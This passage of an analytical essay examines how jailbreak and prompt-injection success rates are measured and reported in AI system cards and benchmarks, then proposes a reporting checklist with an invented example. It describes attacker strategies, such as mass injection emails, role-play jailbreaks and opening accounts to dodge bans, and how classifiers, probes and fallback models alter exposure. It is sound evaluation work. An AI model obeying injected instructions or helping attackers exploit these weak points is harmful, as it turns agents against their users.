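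In the same chapter, Anthropic describes a different attacker who sends a single email to a thousand inboxes. The one-attempt rate fits this attacker better. Anthropic writes that the email compromises every agent that summarizes it. This is the extreme case from the second section, where all the agents fail together.

Attacks work best on the models they were written for, so Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions. That makes the comparison fairer, but every rate in the table comes from attacks written for other models. Someone who worked directly on Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model, but in July Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5.

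The Fable 5.1 rates also rest on few successes. Anthropic's run counts add up to five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the runs share 37 scenarios. Most of the risk was in agents that operated a computer through its screen. Within 15 attempts, attacks on these agents succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that used other tools.

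### Checking the published rates against each other

If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.4% chance of success, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.996^15, or 5.8%. The published figure is 4.8%. Rounding explains only part of the difference, since even a true one-attempt rate of 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, would give 5.1%.

The ten-attempt rate is a more precise check because rounding affects it less. A rate of 3.6% within ten attempts implies about 5.4% within fifteen, or at least 5.3% after allowing for rounding.

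The remaining gap probably arises because some scenarios are much harder than others. For example, if attacks had a 3.2% chance of success per attempt on one eighth of the scenarios and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 0.4%, but the rate would be 3.5% within ten attempts and 4.8% within fifteen, close to the published figures. Many other distributions would fit too. If all fifteen attacks on a scenario were different, differences in their success rates wouldn't explain the gap, because they would make at least one success slightly more likely.

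A gap of one percentage point at 15 attempts can grow much larger with more attempts. At 100 attempts, equal difficulty would give 33%, while the example in which only an eighth of scenarios are vulnerable would give 12%. In Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, the gap was already large at 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Single attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply 38% within 15 attempts if all scenarios were equally hard, but the published rate was 20.0%.

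Anthropic also pointed out in July that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Comparing ASR@1 with ASR@15 is fair here, though normally a mistake, because the model that did worse faced the weaker attacker. The safeguards were less comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some.

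### The same k with a different attacker

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two cards, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. If the old scenarios still had a rate of 2.0% and every scenario counted equally, the nine new ones would have to average 13.5% to produce the September figure.

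The new attacks may not be the only cause, because the safeguards also changed. In September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which filter dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request to a newer model, an older model can answer instead. For cybersecurity, that model is Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts in July.

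Anthropic reports that this fallback didn't make Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 less robust on the benchmark, but the published figures for Opus 5 don't separate the effects of the fallback and the new attacks. A reader who saw only "k = 15" in both cards might conclude that Opus 5 had become easier to attack. Scores from different editions of a benchmark are comparable only if the testers rerun the old models under the new conditions, as Gray Swan did here.

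### Attackers trained on the test scenarios

Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers rarely know the exact target and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

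The assumption underestimates some attackers in one respect. Shade has practised on the exact tasks, which few outsiders could do, but it hasn't trained against the new model. A funded team with access to Fable 5.1 could do that.

The September card includes results for an older version of Shade and a stronger one. It also includes results with prompt injection probes, which inspect material before the agent acts on it. All results in this table are for models with extended thinking turned on.

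| Attacker and target | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Older Shade, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

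With the stronger attacker, the probes reduced Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt by 77%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore prevent about three quarters of the successes of someone who sends one injection to each of many victims, but would hardly affect someone who can make 200 attempts at the same target.

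Whether successful attacks are measured per attempt or per scenario can also change which model looks safer. With probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate per attempt, but Sonnet 5 had one fewer vulnerable scenario, a difference that could easily be chance. A test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, with 14 scenarios and 2,800 attempts per model, showed the same pattern. Without probes, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Anthropic treats the difference in attempt rates as noise, which seems right with so few successes.

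### When a safeguard changes the target

Most of the responses in the Shade tests of Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8. In the older coding test, the cybersecurity classifier sent Opus 4.8 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, and no attack succeeded in those. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request it answered. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 64% suggests that the attack worked on roughly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

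Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the stronger test, and no attack succeeded. If those requests had been independent and representative, the true rate of successful attacks would probably be below about 0.1%. But these were only the requests the classifier let through, and the attacks among them may have been weaker than the ones it caught.

A safeguard against one threat therefore seems to have increased exposure to another. The clearest case is Opus 5. In the July card, the Shade attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, when 57% of Opus 5's requests with valid responses went to Opus 4.8, the older Shade attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. Anthropic attributes the differences between its models in this test almost entirely to the fallback, and says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

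The label "safeguards on" isn't precise enough here. The September figures suit customers whose requests go through the fallback, but they aren't a good basis for deciding whether the newer model itself resists prompt injection better than its predecessor.

The run counts and the headline figures don't always match either. Anthropic reports that, on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that a fallback model answered and 1.43% of those that Fable 5 answered itself. Both rates are higher than the headline rate of 0.6%, so no weighted average of them can equal it. Perhaps the headline rate weights each scenario or type of agent equally, while the other two weight each run equally.

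#### Zero successes in the browser

The browser test has yet another kind of attacker. Its attacks came from tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic attributes them to professional red teamers. Anthropic applied them to newer models in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Against Fable 5.1 without probes or other protection against injection, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, in ten environments. If every environment had been equally vulnerable, about 26 would have had at least one success at that rate.

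No attack succeeded against auto mode, which combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. If the environments were a random sample of a larger population, the 95% upper limit on success within ten attempts would be 2.7%. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to attacks designed to defeat auto mode.

### Four hundred calls and 74 hours

Anthropic's test of cybersecurity misuse gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the target. The attacker is a language model without the usual safety training, playing the part of a human tester. It is told when the safeguards block a request and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal in an isolated environment, such as a simulated ransomware attack, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

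The program scores only the outcome of a whole run, so each run counts as one attempt and this doesn't measure ASR@400. Anthropic now uses eight runs per model. If a task fails in all eight, the chance that a new run would succeed could still be as high as 31%.

This test fits a persistent individual who has good automation and isn't afraid of losing an account. At the second section's example ban risk of 5% per call, an account would last about 20 calls on average, so 400 calls would take about 20 accounts. The test found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

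Human testers' effort is better measured in hours than by a value of k. Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in 74 hours, but these weren't thousands of independent attempts, because the testers kept learning and split tasks into innocent-looking parts.

The team's failure to find a universal jailbreak in 74 hours provides only a limited guarantee. If such a team found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 74 hours would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one every 25 hours. A constant rate is unlikely because attackers learn as they work, so this calculation mainly shows how little 74 hours of testing can rule out.

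Two other outside tests provide even less information about persistence. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts, but that count doesn't show how many different goals the prompts covered or how much skill it took to write them. Gray Swan ran Shade on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. Shade got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The 95% upper limit on the success rate for similar harmful questions is 3%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts Shade made at each question, so readers can't tell which value of k that limit applies to.

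### What an average refusal rate leaves open

The simplest attacker in the card asks for something harmful without disguising the request. Anthropic gave Claude Code, its coding agent, 61 malicious requests and ran each ten times. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 90.3% of the time, so it didn't refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs.

Those 59 runs could all come from six requests, if the model never refused five of them and refused the sixth only once. They could also come from 59 different requests, if the model refused each one nine times out of ten. If a run without a refusal counts as a success, ASR@10 is 6 out of 61 (10%) in the first case and 59 out of 61 (97%) in the second.

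The same reasoning gives limits for any test with k attempts per goal and a mean success rate of m. A goal with any success has between 1 and k of them. The number of such goals is therefore at most the total number of successes, and at least that total divided by k. Dividing by the number of goals gives

m ≤ ASR@k ≤ the smaller of k × m and 100%.

If all 61 requests had been equally hard and the runs independent, ASR@10 would be about 64%. Almost any determined user would then get through, even though no single request would look especially dangerous. The opposite extreme, where a handful of requests account for all the successes, calls for a different response from the developer. Retrying gains the attacker almost nothing in that case, and better training on those few requests might solve the problem.

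We can't even tell from the averages which model is safer against someone who retries. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time in the same test, leaving about 100 runs without a refusal, so its ASR@10 is between 16% and 100%. It could resist a persistent user much better than Mythos 5.1 or much worse. Anthropic has the ten results for each request, so it could publish the exact figure without rerunning the test.

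A failure to refuse isn't necessarily a working attack, and the test leaves out safeguards that may run in the real product. In July, Anthropic reported an 89.00% refusal rate for Opus 5, also with 61 malicious requests and ten runs each. Because Anthropic updates the test between cards, the lower 83.6% isn't evidence that the model became less cautious.

### Averages from OpenAI's automated attacker

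OpenAI measures prompt injection with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In the indirect tests, which hid instructions in material such as web pages and emails, the average attack success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

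These are rates per attack attempt, so they fit a sender who reaches each victim once. For an attacker with 15 chances at the same target, the chance of succeeding at least once could be anywhere from 3.8% to 57% when the average per attempt is 3.77%.

The Gray Swan results in Anthropic's July card put the same three models in the opposite order.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
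|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Both results could be correct. GPT-Red generates its own attacks, while Gray Swan replays attacks that people wrote, and the models or their safeguards may have changed between July and August. The number of attempts could also contribute to the difference, if Sol's failures were concentrated in a few scenarios and Luna's were spread across many. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An average success rate of 2.94% per attempt allows at most 44.1% within 15 attempts, so Luna could reach 43.9% on OpenAI's tests only if almost every success came from a different set of 15 attempts.

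A customer choosing between these models should therefore decide which attacker is more realistic before looking at the ranking. General claims of progress call for the same caution. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released after GPT-5.6 Sol, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", including over longer runs, based on offline tests and testing by people inside and outside the company. A reader would need to know how many attempts the testers made and how they adapted them to apply this claim to a particular attacker.

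Outside tests can include attackers that a developer's card leaves out. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Promptfoo, which tests AI systems, had raised the jailbreak success rate on the older GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% with attacks that took several turns. These attacks were more persistent but also used a different method, so the increase doesn't show what repeating the original attacks would have achieved.

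### One known jailbreak, used once

The industry consortium MLCommons tests a much less persistent attacker. The attacker in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sends a single prompt, sees the response and has no access to the model's internals. The researchers sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreaks.

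The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

The 18.65% is an average over 11 attacks, so it applies to an attacker who picks one of them at random. Maple and colleagues used separate requests to choose the most effective settings for each attack, but they didn't let the attacker choose between attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with only 12% to 15% for several other categories. An attacker who had read the results would choose role-play and succeed nearly twice as often as the average.

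Three large models had a negative Resilience Gap, meaning that on average they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given answers that the judge misclassified. Even against these models, access to jailbreaks doesn't make a real attacker with more than one attempt less dangerous, because the attacker can still send the plain request.

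The gap also differed between small and large models. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. The average over all eight was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues treat this difference as preliminary because they tested so few models. They also warn against treating the fall from 19.8 points in an earlier edition as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

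#### What the judge's error rates can't correct

The absolute rates are uncertain because the judge makes errors. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, even if all of them were safe. Both benchmark averages are far below that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark.

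One possible reason is that the labelled set contained more ambiguous responses and the benchmark more plain refusals. Whatever the cause, readers can't use the published error rates to correct the 18.65%. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and grade each model relative to a reference model instead. This comparison helps if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models, but they acknowledge that its errors may vary between models and attacks.

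The benchmark is most useful to buyers comparing models on the same well-known jailbreaks. Keeping the exact attacks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. But the benchmark wasn't designed to predict what happens when the same user tries again.

### Comparing the attackers

These evaluations assume attackers with very different skills and opportunities.

| Evaluation | Unit and k | Adaptive or static | Safeguards | Implied attacker | Good for |
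|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests | Agent run; mean of 10 per request | Static, no disguise | Product instructions on, extra safeguards off | Someone who asks a coding agent openly | Checking the model's own refusals |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Agent run; k = 1, 10 and 15 | Static, taken from competitions | For Claude, blocking classifiers on and injection probes off | Someone who reuses proven messages | Comparing models within one edition |
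| Shade on coding agents | Agent run; mean and k = 200 | Trained on earlier models, then run unchanged | Blocking classifiers on; with and without probes | A funded team that knows the scenarios | Stress tests and measuring what probes add |
| Browser attacks | Agent run; mean and k = 10 | Static, developed on an older model | With and without auto mode | A skilled sender who hasn't studied the new model | Checking a product's protection against known attacks |
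| Automated cybersecurity attacker | Run of up to 400 calls; 8 runs per model | Adaptive | On | A persistent individual who avoids bans | Finding out whether misuse works from start to finish |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours of testing; no fixed k | Adaptive, human | On | A skilled team with limited time | Discovering weaknesses that automated tests miss |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Attack attempt; mean | Attacks from a trained model | Unclear from the averages | A sender with one chance per victim | Tracking the average risk of an injection |
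| MLCommons benchmark | Single response; mean over 11 attacks | Static | Only those built into the model | Someone who copies one known jailbreak | Comparing models and measuring what jailbreaks add |

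## What to report, with a worked example

Readers of system cards often have to work out which attacker a figure describes. Testers could tell them, usually on a single page. The checklist below has twelve items.

| What to report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The attacker, in one sentence | Whether the result applies to the people the reader worries about |
| What counts as a goal, an attempt and a success | Whether 5% means 5% of requests, responses or conversations |
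| k, and where it comes from | Whether a real attacker could make that many attempts |
| Target calls, computation, money and hours | Who could afford the attack |
| Whether the attacks adapt | Whether a low rate reflects a strong defence or old attacks |
| Which safeguards were on, including bans | Whether the figure describes the model or the whole product |
| The curve of ASR against k | How a more or less persistent attacker would do |
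| The spread across goals | Whether a few requests need fixing or all of them are slightly weak |
| The judge's errors, and who checked them | Whether the successes are real and how many the judge missed |
| Intervals, and what they cover | Whether a difference between two systems could be chance |
| Which values are extrapolated, and how | Which figures anyone has observed |
| Attempts and successes for each goal | What the rate would be at another k, or whether the published one is right |

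An experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much some of these items matter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's prompt injection tests on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks not used in developing them.

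CAISI then looked more closely at five malicious tasks. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the rate after 25 would have been close to 100%, so some attacks must have had very little chance of working. The average also hid how much success rates differed by type of harm. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, but they were much less successful at the more elaborate task of stealing files and demanding a ransom.

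Counts for each goal are the easiest item on the list to report, since a test of 200 goals needs a file of only 200 lines. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack, where appropriate.

### A one-page report

The system and all the results below are invented.

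#### Assistant Q: resistance to repeated harmful requests, November 2026

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone without special skills who wants one harmful answer and keeps rewording the request, but learns nothing from refusals |
| Goals | 200 requests, drawn at random from a pool of 5,000 that policy specialists wrote |
| Attempt | One random rewording of the request and one response |
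| Success | The response gives practical help with the request, according to a written rubric |
| Values of k | 1 for a casual user; 20 for a persistent user with one account, because about 5% of failed attempts lead to a ban; 1,000 for a script with 50 accounts per goal. The testers fixed all three before the test. |
| Cost | One target call and one call to a rewording model per attempt, about $0.02 together; two days of set-up by one engineer |
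| Adaptive | No |
| Safeguards | All filters on, as in the public product; bans off for the test accounts |
| Judge | A language model marked 230 of the 10,000 responses as successes. Two people read all 230 and confirmed 200. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 9,770 and found no missed successes. |
| Extrapolation | Beta(0.1, 4.9), fitted to the counts by maximum likelihood; the standard error of α is 0.02 |
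| Not covered | Attackers who learn from refusals, conversations of several turns, languages other than English |

| k | Attacker | Goals achieved | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual user | 2% | 1.2% to 2.8% | Measured |
| 5 | | 7% | 5% to 10% | Measured |
| 20 | Persistent user | 16% | 11% to 20% | Measured |
| 50 | | 22% | 16% to 28% | Measured |
| 1,000 | Script | 42% | 32% to 52%, if the Beta model is right | Extrapolated |

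| Successes in 50 attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 156 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The last eight goals had 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16 and 23 successes. A public file gives the count and type of harm for each goal. Approved reviewers can also see the wordings and responses.

### Checking the report

A reader can recompute every measured rate by applying the subset formula to the last table. For example, a goal with one success in 50 attempts has a 20/50, or 40%, chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The 14 goals of this kind therefore add 5.6 to the expected number of goals achieved at k = 20. Together, the 44 goals with at least one success contribute 31.4, which is 16% of the 200 goals.

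The table also shows that twelve goals produced 130 of the 200 successes. Fixing those twelve would cut the one-attempt rate from 2% to 0.7%, but ASR@50 would fall only from 22% to 16%, because 32 other goals had at least one success.

The check of the judge's accuracy supports the casual user's one-attempt rate much better than the figures for persistent attackers. It found no missed successes in a random 1,000 responses, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 28 among all 9,770. These would raise the one-attempt rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%. If each was on a different goal with no recorded success, however, they would raise the ASR@50 from 22% to 36%.

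The 42% forecast needs the most caution because a thousand attempts is 20 times the tested budget, and published tests support forecasts only up to about ten times the tested budget. The interval of 32% to 52% also assumes that the Beta model is correct. If the 156 goals with no successes are all impossible, the rate stays at about 22%. If the exponent rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in attempts, roughly as Biroli measured, the rate reaches 64%. A careful report would print both figures beside the forecast.

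### What each figure can decide

The provider can use the 2% figure to plan for ordinary use. If people who ask only once send 10,000 such requests a month, about 200 of those requests will get a harmful answer, provided they resemble the test set. An advertisement that called the product "98% safe" would be misleading, because someone willing to ask 50 times achieves 22% of the goals.

The provider can use the 16% to decide whether the product is ready for release with its current ban rule. Suppose it had decided beforehand that a persistent user with one account should achieve at most 10% of the goals. The product fails, because the whole interval is above that limit. The provider could also use the curve to find a stricter ban rule. If each failed attempt had a 20% chance of triggering a ban instead of 5%, a persistent user would get about five attempts and achieve 7% of the goals, with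 an interval just under the limit. The provider would have to weigh that improvement against locking out more legitimate users. The 16% doesn't apply to a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal, since this test didn't include one.

The 42% figure is relevant to whether the provider should make accounts harder to get. That decision doesn't depend on the exact forecast, because even the lowest estimate, 22%, is more than twice the limit. A release rule such as "below 45% at 1,000 attempts" would need a more precise forecast. A competitor could misuse the 42% by comparing it with the one-attempt rate for its own model.

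None of these figures is enough to conclude that the model is safe on a particular request. Even if 50 attempts at one goal all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be 5.8%, which would give a persistent user a 70% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. If the test set included a request for help with a biological weapon, the provider would need to test that request far more times before relying on the result.

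### Official and industry guidance

Official guidance covers most of the checklist, but it is spread across separate documents. Some documents describe the attacker carefully but give little detail on statistics. Those with more statistical detail mostly cover tests of what models can do, with no attacker involved.

The second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), belongs to the first group. It recommends documenting each red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and comparing these with what a real attacker would have. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. Its documentation list includes a "high-level summary" of results, with the red team's level of success, but not the number of attempts, the judge's errors or the results for each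 goal, so Assistant Q's developer could follow the list and publish only the 2%.

CAISI, the institute's successor, published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's section on analysing and reporting results, and says guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. NIST has also published statistical models for measuring uncertainty and demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These methods could help with the intervals on the checklist, but they don't determine which attacker to simulate.

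The same gap appears in international guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to balance the number of test items and trials against cost. Following this advice would improve a jailbreak test, but the document excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results.

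#### The United Kingdom's approach

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers first write down a requirement that their safeguards must meet, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions. They then describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers need thresholds on their metrics if the results are to guide release decisions.

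*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example, and its method comes closest to the checklist. Each red teamer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The developer tells red teamers when they would have been banned, without actually banning them, and counts the delay a ban would have caused as time spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then extrapolates the curves and estimates how many novices would persist that long and how much harm they might cause.

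The method grades answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model without safeguards, so a vague answer doesn't count as a full success. Its weak point is the last step, estimating harm, which depends on experts' guesses about how long attackers are willing to try. A reader who disagrees with those guesses needs the original curves to draw a different conclusion.

For capability tests, the institute similarly wants people to interpret estimates of a model's cyber risks in light of the computing budget used to produce them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

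#### The EU Code and the Frontier Model Forum

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a good reason to derive k from a real attacker. The chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the part closest to the checklist. Companies that sign the code must test with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model, for example by adjusting rate limits and computing budgets.

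The code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) stresses continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on risks and safeguards before releasing a model, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. A company could include all twelve items in that report, even if it published fewer.

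The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes testing safeguards both separately and together. It reports that many developers give testers at least the access and resources they expect attackers to have, which makes the risk estimates conservative. It also suggests combining the effort needed to get past safeguards with estimates of how many attackers would make that effort. These passages mostly describe what developers do or might do, and they don't set a common format for results. None of the titles in the Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, is about reporting attack success rates.

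### Objections to reporting several attackers

Busy readers want one number. A tester can give them the figure that matters for the decision at hand, as long as it includes k, as in "16% within 20 attempts". Someone will probably still quote the percentage without k, but they are less likely to do so by accident when both are in the same phrase.

Testing at large k is expensive, and reading the flagged responses may be a bigger burden than the bill. Running all 200 goals 1,000 times would cost about $4,000 at Assistant Q's prices, and the judge would flag roughly 4,600 responses for people to read. Testing 20 randomly chosen goals at the full budget would cost $400 and leave about 460 responses to read, enough for a rough check on the forecast. Testers can plot the curve up to k = 50 from attempts they have already made. A tester who can run only five attempts per goal can still publish a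 useful ASR@5, as long as nobody presents it as the risk from an attacker using a script.

A more serious objection is that a high k makes every system look unsafe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Whether a model ever failed therefore couldn't separate the models, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

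Another way to separate systems at a high k is to compare the average number of calls per request. He and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded on 97% to 99.5% of requests within 100 calls on each of five models, so ASR@100 hardly distinguished them. But the average number of calls ranged from 2.5 to 7.1, a nearly threefold difference. They recommend publishing the whole curve, which shows such differences.

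A low k has the opposite fault, because it makes systems that fail after a few tries look safer than they are. On CAISI's five malicious tasks, the results looked considerably safer at one attempt than at 25. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures under repeated requests. No single k avoids both faults, so evaluators should choose k to match the attacker's persistence and budget, and report the curve across values of k alongside the result.

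#### Details that could help attackers

Some items on the checklist can help attackers more than others if published. Successful wordings are the most dangerous to publish and the least necessary for checking the statistics. Reports can list the counts for each goal under code numbers, but listing them by type of harm still shows attackers where the system is weakest. Even k can be useful to attackers, who can learn from Assistant Q's report that about one failed attempt in twenty leads to a ban and use that to decide how many accounts to open.

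A developer could publish k and give its derivation only to outside reviewers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends sharing as much about evaluations as public safety allows, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests publishing redacted versions of the case for a system's safeguards. If the derivation is withheld, however, the public has to trust the reviewers. Safety is not a good reason to leave out the interval, the judge's error rate or the label "extrapolated", because they help attackers very little.

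#### Choosing k after seeing the results

Developers may also pick the k that favors their system. Suppose a competitor's system has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal.

| k | Assistant Q | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 16% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% |

The competitor would prefer to publish results at k = 1 or 5, and Assistant Q's developer would prefer k = 50. Each could claim that its own system is safer using only accurate numbers.

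To avoid choosing k based on the results, the developer can record the attacker, k and the pass mark in a dated document and give it to an outside reviewer before testing starts. But a developer who tested last year's model can roughly predict the new curve, and so can still choose a k that favors its model. Having a regulator or an industry body set k would remove that advantage, but the value might not suit every product. Either way, if the developer publishes the counts for each goal, readers who doubt the chosen k can calculate the rate at any other k, up to the number of attempts in the test.
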